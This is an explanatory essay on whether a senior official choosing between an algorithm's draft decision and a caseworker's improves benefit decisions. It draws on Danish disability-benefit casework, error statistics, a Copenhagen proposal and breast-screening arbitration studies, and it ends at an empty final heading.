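# Choosing between an algorithm's decision and a caseworker's: the experienced official as a check in public administration

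## How an administrative case is decided, and where an algorithm enters

Public authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a dismissed worker qualifies for unemployment benefit, whether a household can get food assistance, or whether a parent can receive money in place of wages while looking after a sick child. The caseworker is the official who prepares or makes the first decision in such a case. Some authorities now also use a recommender, software that proposes an outcome, a score or a drafted decision.

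In some proposals for automated administration, an algorithm (the recommender) and a caseworker decide the same case separately. An experienced official (the reviewer) then chooses between their results and signs the decision. This choice is called arbitration. Whether arbitration is useful depends on what goes into an administrative decision and where such decisions usually go wrong. Both are easiest to see in a case decided without an algorithm.

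### A parent applies

Denmark pays parents who stop working or cut their hours to care for a seriously ill or disabled child. Section 87 of the Child Act, which took over the rule from an older statute in January 2024, requires the municipality to cover the lost earnings of a person who supports a child under 18 at home. The child must have a substantial and permanent loss of physical or mental functioning or a serious chronic or long-term illness. Care at home must be a necessary consequence of the child's condition, and it must be most expedient for the mother or father to provide it. The payment is based on the parent's earlier income, up to a ceiling of 35,247 kroner a month in 2024.

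Suppose that a parent applies and the doubtful point is the illness. Under the Danish wording, the illness must be serious and also either chronic or long-term. English versions sometimes give the test as "serious, chronic or long-term", which wrongly suggests that any one of the three is enough. The official guidance, Social- og Boligministeriet's *Vejledning om hjælp og støtte til børn og unge med funktionsnedsættelse* (2024), explains the terms. An illness is serious if it has grave consequences in daily life. Chronic illnesses normally last for several years, and long-term ones for a year or more, though a shorter illness does not rule out support. A diagnosis is neither necessary nor decisive. The caseworker therefore cannot decide from a list of diseases and has to find out how the illness affects the particular child's daily life.

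The work starts with gathering those facts, which the municipality is legally required to do. The caseworker collects medical statements, reports from the school and the parent's own account, and establishes how many hours the parent would otherwise work. If the file contains important facts that count against the parent, and the parent presumably does not know they are there, the caseworker must put them to the parent before deciding. Facts also go out of date. Ankestyrelsen's *Handicapsagsbarometret 2025* (2025), a review of municipal files by Denmark's national appeals board, describes a municipality that stopped payments to the parent of a child who had had lymphoma. The municipality relied on a medical certificate about six months old, without checking how the child had fared since. The certificate recorded no remaining signs of cancer, but it also stated that the child still felt the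 effects of treatment and that children return to full schooling at very different speeds.

The caseworker then looks up earlier decisions. Ankestyrelsen publishes decisions of principle, which settle recurring questions. One of them concerns children who take medicine, such as for ADHD. Officials should normally assess such a child by how the child functions on the medicine, unless stopping it would put the child's life in acute danger or create an immediate risk of substantial and lasting loss of function. A caseworker who misses that decision may base the assessment on the wrong level of functioning.

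The last step is the letter. The duty to give reasons is an authority's legal obligation to state the facts and law behind its decision. In Denmark it applies to any written decision that does not grant the applicant's request in full. The letter must cite the rules, briefly state the facts that carried significant weight, and, where the rules leave room for discretion, give the main considerations that guided it. A refusal to our parent would cite section 87, describe the illness and its effect on the child's day, and explain why that effect does not count as serious. It would not have to recount everything the caseworker considered.

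In some offices a senior official, such as a head of office, reads the draft, amends it and signs it. The official can send a file back for more facts, and may remember how the office treated similar families or know of a change in medical practice that the published precedents don't yet reflect. The signature also makes someone answerable for the result. But the official usually sees only one proposed answer and judges it from a file the caseworker assembled.

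### What happens on appeal

A parent who disagrees with the decision can appeal to Ankestyrelsen, but the municipality must first reconsider the case itself. Ankestyrelsen can then uphold, change or annul the decision, or send the case back for the municipality to decide again. It usually sends a case back because important information is missing or the procedure went badly wrong, so that often doesn't settle whether the parent was entitled to the money.

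An older case shows how far officials can differ. Ankestyrelsen (2002) dealt with a mother whose child was born ten weeks early, weighing 1,150 grams. She asked for four to six months of support after her maternity leave. Her doctor wrote that the child was not thriving and, because of the risk of infection, should not be looked after with other children for the time being. A hospital consultant found the child neurologically normal but recommended another half-year at home. The municipality's medical adviser thought that the child's health did not have grave consequences in daily life, and the municipality refused her request.

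The mother appealed to the local appeals board of the time with two further statements, from a health visitor and a second consultant, and won. The board stressed that the child was still not thriving and that infections could bring serious complications. The municipality then appealed, objecting that the board had relied on the general risks of premature birth rather than on this child's condition. Ankestyrelsen restored the refusal because the medical papers did not establish a serious chronic or long-term illness, and doctors' advice that home care would be sensible was not enough. The mother kept what she had already received.

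The decision went from refusal to grant and back to refusal, although the file barely changed. The three bodies largely agreed about the child's medical history but disagreed about whether it met a legal description. In a case like this, the "correct" answer is the one the highest competent body settled on, and an experienced official could reasonably have picked the other one the day before.

### What counts as a good decision

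A good decision has the correct outcome, is consistent with those of other officials, and gives adequate reasons. Decisions often meet one of these standards but not another. Ankestyrelsen describes a municipality that refused support for a child with ADHD without considering whether to assess the child with or without medicine. The reasons were defective, but the outcome was right because a doctor had confirmed that stopping the medicine would not bring the dangers that call for the exception. The board would have upheld the refusal. In another case, the parent of an autistic child received the twelve hours a week she asked for, but the municipality had never established when she would otherwise have been at work, so nobody could tell whether twelve was the right number.

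Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, use the phrase "benefits roulette" for a system in which the outcome may depend more on which official gets the case than on its facts. They treat consistency as part of due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, as when officials all misread a rule in the same way or a program refuses everyone.

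Official measures of decision quality tend to cover some parts of a decision and miss others. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe how the US Department of Labor audits state-run unemployment insurance. Each quarter it takes a random sample of 60 to 100 decisions from a state and scores each out of 100. Auditors deduct points for poor fact-gathering, misapplied law and weak written reasons, and a decision that scores below 95 fails. A state performs acceptably if three-quarters of its decisions pass. Between 2010 and 2019 states reached that level only 52 per cent of the time. The audit covers both outcome and reasons, but it examines decisions one at a time, so it cannot show whether a second official would have decided the same case the same way.

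### How often human decisions go wrong

Errors in decisions on the Danish benefit for lost earnings are unusually well documented, because Ankestyrelsen checked cases that nobody had appealed. It examined 385 decisions from all 98 municipalities, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one legal defect in 54 per cent. It would have overturned 48 per cent had the parents appealed. Of the 250 decisions that required reasons, 34 per cent gave inadequate ones.

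Most of the 48 per cent were decisions that the board would have sent back (39 per cent of all decisions) rather than changed (8 per cent) or annulled (2 per cent). The most common defect was missing information, which affected 41 per cent of the files. So in most of these cases the municipality had not done enough work to support any answer, and it is unclear whether the parent received the right one. The board also saw only the papers that municipalities sent in, so some files may have looked less complete than they were.

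Appeals give a similar rate. In 2024 the board overturned 48.9 per cent of appealed child-disability decisions (Social- og Boligministeriet, 2025). The minister warned that such a figure covers only appealed decisions and does not measure casework in general. The review of unappealed files is therefore better evidence.

In the United States, the comparable figure for food assistance is the case and procedural error rate. Ho and colleagues explain that it measures the share of refusals with either a wrong result or a procedural fault. In fiscal year 2024 the rate was 43.81 per cent nationally, 18.40 in Idaho and 82.30 in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* error table. Magesh and colleagues describe it as the share of refusals that are "incorrect", which is fair only if the word includes refusals that reached the right result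 but had, say, a defective notice. A separate measure, the payment error rate, covers overpayments and underpayments in the money states pay out. It was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026).

Delay is the other complaint. Before the pandemic, American states made roughly 90 per cent of first unemployment payments within three weeks. The rate fell to nearly 50 per cent when claims surged and stayed at or below 80 per cent until 2023, according to Ho and colleagues' analysis of Department of Labor timeliness reports. In the Danish review, municipalities missed their own published deadlines in 122 of the 255 cases where the board could check. Appeals add to the wait. Ankestyrelsen reports that its average time for municipal social and employment cases rose from 27.5 weeks in 2024 to 34.6 weeks in 2025.

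The figures above show that a caseworker's decision is not a safe standard for judging a machine's, but software would not necessarily do better, so both need checking. Michigan introduced an automated system in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, and according to Magesh and colleagues it falsely accused more than 20,000 people.

### What software can supply

Software can be used at almost any step of a case. Ankestyrelsen planned to test language technology on two steps of its own casework during 2026. Some tools help only with the facts. Magesh and colleagues built one with Colorado's unemployment agency that does not recommend who should win a claim. It uses language models that they trained on past claims. The first model reads what the worker and the employer have written about the end of a job and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep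 on a night shift. The official picks from these or adds others, a second model drafts questions, and the official edits them before they go out.

A recommender comes closer to the decision. It may only retrieve a precedent. For the child with ADHD, it would find the decision of principle about medicine, and the caseworker would judge whether it fits. It can also produce a score, such as an estimated probability that a child's illness counts as serious, but somebody must still decide how high a score is high enough. It can also propose an outcome, either grant or refuse. At most, it drafts the full decision letter, including the facts, the rules and the reasons. An official can compare the reasons in a draft with the file, but has very little to test in a bare score. However, fluent reasons may also make a wrong outcome look sound.

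All of these depend on past decisions and the current file, and both can be faulty. A model trained on past municipal decisions learns to predict what caseworkers did, which is not always what the law required. For the Danish benefit, the training data could well resemble the files that Ankestyrelsen reviewed, nearly half of which would have failed on appeal. Missing facts are even harder to correct for. A recommender that reads the same incomplete file as the caseworker lacks the same facts, and a reviewer choosing between their answers may find that the file supports neither.

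People also respond to machines in ways that have little to do with the merits of a case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than the alternative. It is hard to tell either from good judgment just by counting how often officials override a recommender, that is, depart from its proposal. An official who almost never overrides it may be careless, or the recommender may almost always be right.

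## The proposal: two drafts and a senior official who chooses

Three legal scholars and a professor of software engineering at the University of Copenhagen have worked out a proposal for arbitration. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways for an authority to let an algorithm draft decisions while an official still signs every one. Its running example is the Danish benefit for lost earnings, so the case of the parent with the sick child can illustrate both designs.

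In the split caseload, either a caseworker or the recommender, chosen at random, drafts each case, and an official finalises the draft. In the administrative Turing test, both draft the same case and the reviewer picks one draft. Only the second design is arbitration, but both are meant to stop the recommender from going stale.

### How a recommender goes stale

A recommender learns from past decisions, much as caseworkers look up how the office decided similar cases. Olsen and colleagues think machine drafting could save time without lowering legal quality, as long as there are many past decisions and most are correct and well reasoned. But caseworkers also respond to things that no past decision mentions, such as a change in policy or available funding, so practice can develop while the law stays the same.

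Training becomes a problem once the recommender drafts most decisions and officials change little in them. If the authority retrains the recommender on the new decisions, the recommender learns from its own output. If the authority stops training after the first round, new drafts rest on increasingly old cases.

Suppose doctors discover that a childhood illness does more lasting harm than they had thought, so it should now count as serious. A recommender trained only on older decisions would keep drafting refusals. Retraining would correct this only if officials had granted some of these applications in the meantime, and officials who mostly sign the drafts they receive would have granted very few. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) describes the same feedback loop in policing. Software sends officers to a neighbourhood, their arrests there enter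 the training data, and the software sends them back, whatever the actual crime rate.

### The split caseload

Suppose the parent applies to an office that uses the split caseload. In the paper's example, the office randomly assigns 80 per cent of cases to the recommender and 20 per cent to caseworkers. If the recommender gets the parent's case, the software connects the facts in the file to the outcomes of earlier cases and drafts a letter, which might be a refusal on the grounds that the illness does not affect daily life seriously enough. If a caseworker gets the case, they write the letter from scratch.

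Either way, the draft then goes to an official who corrects and signs it. In the 2019 version of the proposal this official was another caseworker, but in a later version it is a senior civil servant, such as a head of office. The parent does not learn who wrote the draft but can still challenge the reasons. All the signed decisions go into a pool, which the authority regularly uses to retrain the recommender.

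The caseworkers' share is meant to bring in new practice. Another hope is that caseworkers who understand why they are drafting by hand will take more care to keep the office's decisions up to date. However, the reviewer sees only one draft of the parent's case. If the recommender drafts a refusal, nobody separately works out whether the illness is serious, and the reviewer has to notice any mistake unaided.

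### The administrative Turing test

The name comes from a test for machine thinking that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the administrative version, the caseworker and the recommender each draft a decision in the parent's case, and the reviewer receives both drafts without knowing who wrote which. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, calls this "author blindness". The authority could prescribe a fixed format to reduce differences in style, though that may not be enough to hide the author.

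A caseworker might write a draft granting support because infections keep the child away from other children for most of the year, while the recommender produces a draft refusing it because earlier children with the same diagnosis managed in day care. The reviewer finalises whichever draft is more convincing about the case and explains the result better to the parent. The signed decision then goes back into the training data.

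The name is slightly misleading, because Turing's judge tries to tell a person from a machine, while the reviewer tries to find the better draft. Olsen and colleagues mix these two aims. They introduce the test as one that permits algorithmic decisions only when a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones, but the reviewer in their procedure never has to guess which draft is the machine's. A machine draft can be right or wrong whether or not it reads like a caseworker's, and the parent needs the reviewer to pick the right draft.

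The proposal leaves some practical points open, including who gathers the facts. If both drafts rest on the same file, a missing school report weakens both. If the caseworker also phones the child's doctor, the human draft will contain facts that the recommender never had. The reviewer may then choose it for that reason alone, and the extra facts may reveal who wrote it. It is also unclear what the reviewer should do when neither draft is good enough. An official who finalises decisions can presumably rewrite one or ask for more information, but that goes well beyond choosing between drafts.

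The 2019 version proposes two drafts for only some cases and suggests 10 per cent. At that rate, the test works more like a continuous quality check than a normal way of deciding cases, and nine in ten parents would have only one draft written for them. Later descriptions omit the figure, so it is unclear how many cases would now get two drafts. That share affects both the cost and what the recommender learns.

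### What the recommender learns from the chosen drafts

Take an office that makes 1,000 decisions a year and retrains its recommender on all of them. Suppose that whenever the reviewer has two drafts, the recommender's wins 75 per cent of the time. The number of new training texts that a person drafted then depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Human-drafted decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
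| Split caseload, half to caseworkers | 500 |
| Split caseload, a fifth to caseworkers | 200 |
| Administrative Turing test in every case | 250 |
| Administrative Turing test in 10 per cent of cases, recommender drafts the rest alone | 25 |
| Administrative Turing test in 10 per cent of cases, a fifth of the rest to caseworkers | 205 |

An even split keeps twice as many caseworker drafts as the administrative Turing test, even though caseworkers draft only half as many cases. The paper's 80/20 split keeps slightly fewer than the test. But with a split caseload, the office sets the human share and can hold it steady, whereas in the test the share depends on the reviewer's choices. If the recommender improves and reviewers choose its draft 90 per cent of the time, only 100 of the 1,000 new texts come from caseworkers. Retraining makes this more likely, because the recommender keeps learning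 from drafts that reviewers liked. That is welcome if reviewers pick correct drafts, but if they tend to pick well-written ones, the recommender will learn to write convincingly whether or not it is right.

Counting texts is a rough measure, though, because the aim is to get new practice into the training data. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases involve the illness that doctors now regard as more harmful, and every caseworker knows this but the recommender does not. If the cases are split evenly between them, caseworkers draft about 10 of the 20, all correctly. In the other 10, the reviewer sees only an outdated machine draft and might catch the error in, say, 2. If the reviewer also accepts the caseworkers' drafts, 12 up-to-date decisions enter the data. In the administrative Turing test, all 20 cases have an up-to-date human draft, so the test adds more up-to-date decisions if the reviewer picks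 that draft more than 12 times.

So the test can preserve sensitivity to context only if the reviewer has it. A reviewer who has heard about the new medical findings will probably recognise why the two drafts differ. But a reviewer who prefers the draft most like the office's earlier decisions will choose the outdated refusal and feed it back to the recommender. That reviewer could also reject the new practice in a split caseload, but would have to overrule the only draft they were given.

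An authority could protect the training data in other ways. Engstrom and Ho mention a remedy from research on predictive policing, where new arrests are added to the data only if the model had not predicted them. A benefits office could similarly retrain mainly on cases where the reviewer rejected or rewrote the recommender's draft, though it would then have to correct for how unusual these cases are. It could also record who drafted each decision and give the human drafts more weight. Neither method would make the human drafts fully independent, because caseworkers also look up earlier decisions, and more and more of those would have started as machine drafts.

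### Which cases the designs suit

The authors present their designs as an idea to develop into a proof of concept. Slosser says the designs suit decisions that officials prepare in writing, in areas where there are many similar cases and earlier practice carries a lot of weight. His examples include land use, consumer complaints, public procurement complaints and certain benefits. He is less sure about harder cases, where the applicant may be owed a fuller explanation.

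He also expects a problem with trust. A parent might accept a standard refusal from an official but not the same words from a machine, even if both letters meet the legal requirements. Not revealing who or what wrote the letter may avoid that reaction in an individual case, but people would still know the authority used such a system.

Slosser's remaining worry is about the standard itself. Under the proposal, machine drafts would have to meet the duty to give reasons as it applies to officials today, with no extra duty to explain how the software works. If officials' reasons are often thin, that could fix the low standard in place. The worry is well founded for the parent's benefit, because Ankestyrelsen's review found weak reasons there, and a recommender that wrote as well as the average municipality would give weak reasons too.

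### What has happened since 2019

There is no known published trial of either design in a working authority, and little published criticism beyond the authors' own. The closest follow-up is LEGALESE, a project that Olsen led from 2020 to 2024 with partners including Ankestyrelsen and the IT company KMD, according to the University of Copenhagen's *LEGALESE* page. The project covered the benefit for lost earnings and a related one for extra expenses. Its software compared a new appeal with Ankestyrelsen's earlier decisions and displayed the most similar ones. Olsen, Højmark-Bertelsen and Schwemer deliberately left out suggested outcomes and drafts because these could encourage automation bias, as they explain in *Applying NLP to Support Legal Decision-making in Administrative Appeal Boards* (2023).

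Four caseworkers tried the first version on 60 cases, with about 10,000 earlier decisions to match against. They found the matches more or less arbitrary, according to the project's own account, *Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller*. For the second of three test rounds, the team switched to a simpler method that matches documents by the rare words they share. It also dropped the applicants' complaints, which ranged from a few lines to 20 pages, and removed place names because the first version had often returned cases from the same municipality. The results on another 60 cases were clearly better but still inconsistent. Most of the useful matches came in easy cases, where the caseworkers needed little help.

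The first version used a model based on BERT, which Google published in 2018. Today's models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how well a recommender could now draft. But some of the difficulty was legal. Two files can use similar language and raise different legal questions, and whether a parent needs to be at home depends on the child's condition, the parent's job and the family's whole situation. The proposed designs require plenty of precedents, and the benefit for lost earnings has them, but it is often hard to say which are really similar.

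The project also showed how much the designs differ from the way Ankestyrelsen works. The board decides more than 1,000 appeals about lost earnings a year, and its caseworkers are expected to finish about one case a day. Olsen, Højmark-Bertelsen and Schwemer learned from interviews that a more experienced colleague supervises new caseworkers during a learning period, after which they decide cases on their own. Having a reviewer finalise every case would therefore add a step, on top of any double drafting.

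Danish projects that use AI in casework often end before the systems enter daily use. Küçüksu and Olsen (2026), in *AI i den offentlige sektor*, look at 40 AI projects that the government, municipalities and regions launched between 2020 and 2022. A 2024 evaluation counted 22 of them as finished, but only 6 of those had gone into operation. These 6 tended to be legally simpler and to affect people's rights less directly. Problems with data were the most common obstacle, followed by doubt about whether the law allowed the system.

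Some fields have their own rules. One executive order, published in the state's legal database Retsinformation, lets municipalities use personal data to train models for the casework it covers, but they may not base decisions under it solely on automated processing. Denmark has no general law of this kind. Its digitalisation agency published a draft in February 2026, but an election stopped it. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, reports that Sønderborg municipality is still waiting for clarity about AI in decision letters, including how Ankestyrelsen, the national appeals board, would judge them.

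### How arbitration differs from other kinds of review

No trial has tested the full design, so the evidence has to come from officials who do related jobs. In arbitration, the reviewer has two separately prepared answers to the same case, and the authority has not yet sent either to the applicant. Other reviewing roles lack at least one of these features, so their results, good or bad, may not apply to arbitration.

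*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee and Alvero, 2026) describes a dominant pattern in which the algorithm serves as a decision aid and trained experts keep the final say. The expert usually sees a score or recommendation before deciding, so there may never be a human answer that the algorithm did not influence. Some agencies withhold predictions for this reason. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Social Security Administration estimated which pending disability claims were likely to succeed and moved those claims forward in the queue, but did not show the estimates to the officials deciding the claims.

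An official may also approve a single machine draft. Copenhagen has introduced this for building permits. According to the city's description, quoted in a 2026 letter from the Danish parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), the software drafts either a decision or a letter about what is missing from the application, and a caseworker then improves the draft. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a similar use in Nevada, where generative AI produces reasons for the referees who decide benefit appeals. It asks whether an official who receives ready-made reasons has still done the thinking that the job requires. The same question arises in a split caseload, where the reviewer has only a machine draft in most cases. In arbitration, the reviewer also has a rival draft, which may prompt them to stop and think.

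Auditors review decisions that the authority has already issued, as the US Department of Labor does when it scores unemployment decisions and Ankestyrelsen does when it reviews municipal files. An audit can reveal that an office keeps making the same mistake, but by then the applicants have received their decisions. The auditor also normally has only one decision to assess in each case, and has to work out independently what a better one would have looked like.

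Appeal bodies likewise deal with decisions that applicants have already received, but only when somebody objects. The objector can say what went wrong and send in new evidence, as the mother of the premature baby did with two more medical statements. American disability claimants can ask first for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge who considers the claim afresh, and then for review by an Appeals Council. In arbitration nobody argues the parent's side, and a parent who is refused may never find out that the other draft would have granted the money.

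### Reserving a random sample for manual decision

Engstrom and Ho propose an arrangement that resembles the split caseload but has a different purpose. Their proposal, which they call prospective benchmarking, would require an agency that adopts an AI tool to set aside a random sample of future cases for officials to decide without it. Comparing the two groups would show whether the tool changes results and whether officials defer to it too much. The manual cases would also keep officials in practice and provide new training data. If the agency bought the tool from a contractor and could not inspect it, it could still use the sample as a standard to hold the contractor to. The main drawback is that the sampled cases miss out on any benefit from the tool.

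In a split caseload, the same reviewer finalises both kinds of draft and may correct the differences between them. Those corrections help applicants but make it harder to tell what the recommender contributed, unless the office keeps the original drafts. A benchmark sample avoids this problem because the whole decision is manual.

However, benchmarking compares groups of cases, so it needs many of them. Suppose an office grants 60 of 100 manual cases and 50 of 100 comparable cases decided with the recommender. Even if the recommender made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. A larger sample would show whether the rates differ, but not which applicants would have had another result. If the caseworker and the recommender each drafted a decision in the same 100 cases, the office could find every case in which they disagreed and read what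 they disagreed about.

The benchmark is human practice, which may itself be poor. Engstrom and Ho show that Social Security judges' decisions differ far more than chance can explain. In one region, one judge granted 8 per cent of disability claims and another 98 per cent. If a tool departs from the average of such decisions, somebody has to work out whether the tool or the average is right. Engstrom and Ho also doubt that agencies will volunteer for this scrutiny, since agencies gain more from announcing successes. They suggest that Congress, the courts or the president could require it.

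### Software that checks the official's draft

At the Social Security Administration, people write the decisions, and a software tool called Insight checks them for about 30 kinds of possible problems. For example, it can compare the age rule cited in a decision with the claimant's date of birth. At the hearing stage, a decision writer prepares a draft from a judge's instructions, and staff can run Insight before the judge issues the decision. At the appeal stage, staff run it on decisions already issued. Glaze and colleagues stress that Insight doesn't make decisions or recommend a particular remedy, and that staff learn to treat each flag as a starting point for their own analysis.

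A similar tool for the parent's benefit might flag a refusal that does not mention how long the illness is likely to last, or a letter about a child with ADHD that omits whether the caseworker assessed the child with or without medicine. An official can check these narrow points against the file, and the office needs only one draft. But the tool would not give a second opinion on whether the illness is serious, so a complete, properly structured letter with the wrong result could pass every check.

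It would probably also be harder to build. American disability decisions follow a fixed five-step test, and staff write them in templates that set out the findings in order. Glaze and colleagues consider this structure essential to Insight's success, because it determines what the software should find and where. A Danish decision about a child's daily life leaves more to the individual writer.

Insight reached all appeals staff in late 2017 and hearing staff in late 2018, but its effect on decisions remains uncertain. The agency's internal studies found that employees who used it spotted more errors and worked faster. But use was voluntary, and Engstrom and Ho point out that the employees who chose it may already have been more motivated. In 2019 the agency's inspector general told managers to set measurable objectives for the tool. Engstrom and Ho suggest testing it more directly by switching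 it off for a random set of cases and comparing the results.

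## When choosing between two decisions beats relying on one

An office with a good algorithm could let it draft every decision and have an official sign. Having a reviewer choose between the algorithm's decision and a caseworker's is worth the extra work only if the reviewer's choices are correct more often than the better of the two would be alone. That depends on how well the reviewer chooses and how often the algorithm and the caseworker are wrong on the same cases.

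Suppose for now that each case has one correct outcome, grant or refuse, and that the reviewer must choose one of the two drafts. Every case then falls into one of four groups. The letters stand for each group's share of all cases:

| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommender right** | a | b |
| **Recommender wrong** | c | d |

The recommender alone is right in a + b of cases, and the caseworker alone in a + c. In groups a and d the two drafts have the same outcome, so the reviewer's choice between them cannot change it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this restriction "agreement" and uses it to work out when a person and an algorithm do better together than either does alone.

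The reviewer's choice matters only in the remaining b + c. Selection accuracy, or q, is how often the reviewer picks the correct result when exactly one of the two is correct. The final share of correct decisions is therefore a + q(b + c). If the recommender is the better drafter, this beats its own score of a + b only when

q > b / (b + c)

A reviewer who always picked the recommender's draft would score exactly b / (b + c), so the reviewer has to beat that score. Picking at random would give a result halfway between the two drafters' results, which is worse than always using the better drafter.

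In a hypothetical office with 1,000 cases, the recommender and the caseworker are both right in 780, only the recommender is right in 100, only the caseworker in 60, and neither in 60. The recommender alone gets 88 per cent right and the caseworker 84. A reviewer who chooses between their decisions improves on the recommender only by picking correctly in more than 62.5 per cent (100/160) of the cases where just one is right. A reviewer who picks correctly in 75 per cent of those cases brings the office to 90 per cent overall, while one who manages only 60 per cent brings it to 87.6, slightly below the recommender alone.

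### Why a better recommender needs a better reviewer

Suppose the office buys a better recommender, and the four groups become 900, 60, 10 and 30. The recommender alone gets 96 per cent right. The threshold rises to 60/70, or about 86 per cent, and even a perfect reviewer could add only one percentage point. The reviewer with a selection accuracy of 75 per cent, who used to add two points, now lowers accuracy to 95.25 per cent.

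The gain shrinks because the caseworker now has only 10 of the recommender's mistakes to correct. The reviewer's task also gets harder, because the recommender is right in six of seven disputes. Siding with the caseworker is therefore probably wrong unless something in the file supports it.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reaches a similar result for a rule that follows whichever of two decision-makers is more confident. If both are right 80 per cent of the time, the rule can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. As their accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the correlation must approach zero for the rule to help. The general pattern also applies to arbitration, but the exact limits don't, because a reviewer who reads the file has more information than the decision-makers' confidence.

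### When the reviewer handles some disputes better than others

Using a single q means assuming that the reviewer is equally good at recognising the recommender's correct drafts and the caseworker's. Let r be the share of group b in which the reviewer picks the recommender's draft, and s the share of group c in which the reviewer picks the caseworker's. The final share correct is a + rb + sc. Review improves on the recommender alone when sc, the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects the recommender's mistake, is larger than (1 − r)b, the share in which the reviewer rejects its correct draft.

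In the first office, a reviewer who leans towards the recommender might have r at 90 per cent and s at 50, and would rescue 30 cases and spoil 10. A colleague who leans towards the caseworkers, with r at 65 per cent and s at about 92, would rescue 55 and spoil 35. Both add 20 correct decisions and have an overall q of 75 per cent, so an office that measured only q could not predict how differently they would perform with the better recommender. The first reviewer would then rescue 5 cases and spoil 6, a net loss of 1 correct decision, while the colleague would rescue about 9 and spoil 21, a net loss of about 12.

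The formula also counts every mistake equally, though wrongly refusing the parent of a sick child may do more harm than wrongly paying one. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) address this by giving one kind of error more weight than the other. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the choice can change which arrangement is best.

### A measured example from breast screening

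In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and other readers arbitrate disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader's opinion with a Google AI system's in the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled the cases that each centre's rules would send to arbitration. Because the records were old, the researchers could see who had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

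The first centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, as in the formula. There were 2,158 disagreements among 23,019 women. The published rates imply that the readers cleared about 1,610 healthy women and wrongly cleared about 53 with cancer. They recalled the rest, at most 175 of whom had cancer, so q is between roughly 75 and 83 per cent.

On its own, though, this figure is a poor measure of how well they did. Across the whole study, about 93 per cent of the women whose cases went to arbitration were healthy, so clearing every woman would have given a q of about 93 per cent while finding no cancers.

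When the AI wrongly recalled a healthy woman, the readers overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases, or 73.8 per cent. They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. In 80 of these, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. The AI had flagged about 105 such later cancers in all, so the readers rejected about three-quarters of its correct warnings about them. The human-and-AI arrangement found 49.2 per cent of the cancers, about the same as two human readers, who found 48.0 per cent.

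Some of those rejections were reasonable. In 36 of the 84 rejected cases where the cancer's position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so it had flagged the woman correctly but for the wrong reason. The readers could also look at earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse.

Whether the readers overruled the AI too often depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed. If missing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall, they overruled the AI too often, at least if a recall would have found all those cancers. Arbitrators can also favour recall. In Danish screening, where the disputes were between human readers, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* found that arbitrators caught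 91.2 per cent of the cancers that reached them but cleared only 52.5 per cent of the healthy women.

Unlike in the full design, readers in the British study worked in pairs, knew which opinion came from the AI, and compared marks on an image rather than written decisions with reasons.

### Mistakes that both drafters make

A reviewer who sees only disagreements never sees group d, the cases in which both drafters made the same mistake. In the first office, with q at 75 per cent, 100 of the 1,000 decisions are still wrong, and 60 of those are in group d. In the breast-screening study, the first reader and the AI both failed to flag about 250 of the 723 women with cancer, while two human readers both failed to flag about 320. The difference arose because the AI flagged the cancers that surfaced later more often than either human reader did. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible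 yet.

The overlap between two drafters' mistakes can matter more than the accuracy of each drafter. Suppose two drafters are each right in 800 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 40 cases, and a perfect reviewer could get 960 right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong in 168, and a perfect reviewer could get at most 832 right. Errors in casework are unlikely to be independent, since a recommender is trained on caseworkers' past decisions and uses the same file as the caseworker.

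The best second opinion may come from a less accurate decision-maker who makes different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared human committees with two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. The committees were less accurate overall than either model, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found almost no overlap between human and AI errors on one dataset. These differences improve decisions only if someone can recognise which answer to trust.

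One way to find shared mistakes is to add another independent opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on screening in Germany in which software examined every mammogram alongside the usual two readers. Of 115 cancers, 10 were flagged only by the software. Adding the software also gave the consensus meeting more cases to review.

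Another option is to let the reviewer write a new decision. This is most useful when a case has more than two possible outcomes. If the recommender proposes 8 hours of support a week, the caseworker proposes 20, and the right number is 12, a reviewer who can only choose between them can see that something is wrong but cannot fix it. Suppose the drafters disagree in this way in 20 of the 60 cases where both are wrong, and the reviewer rewrites half of them correctly. The office then gets 91 per cent right instead of 90. But a reviewer who rewrites freely will also sometimes replace a correct draft, which lowers q. If the file lacks a necessary fact, the reviewer should send it back, because rewriting will not help.

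### What the second draft costs

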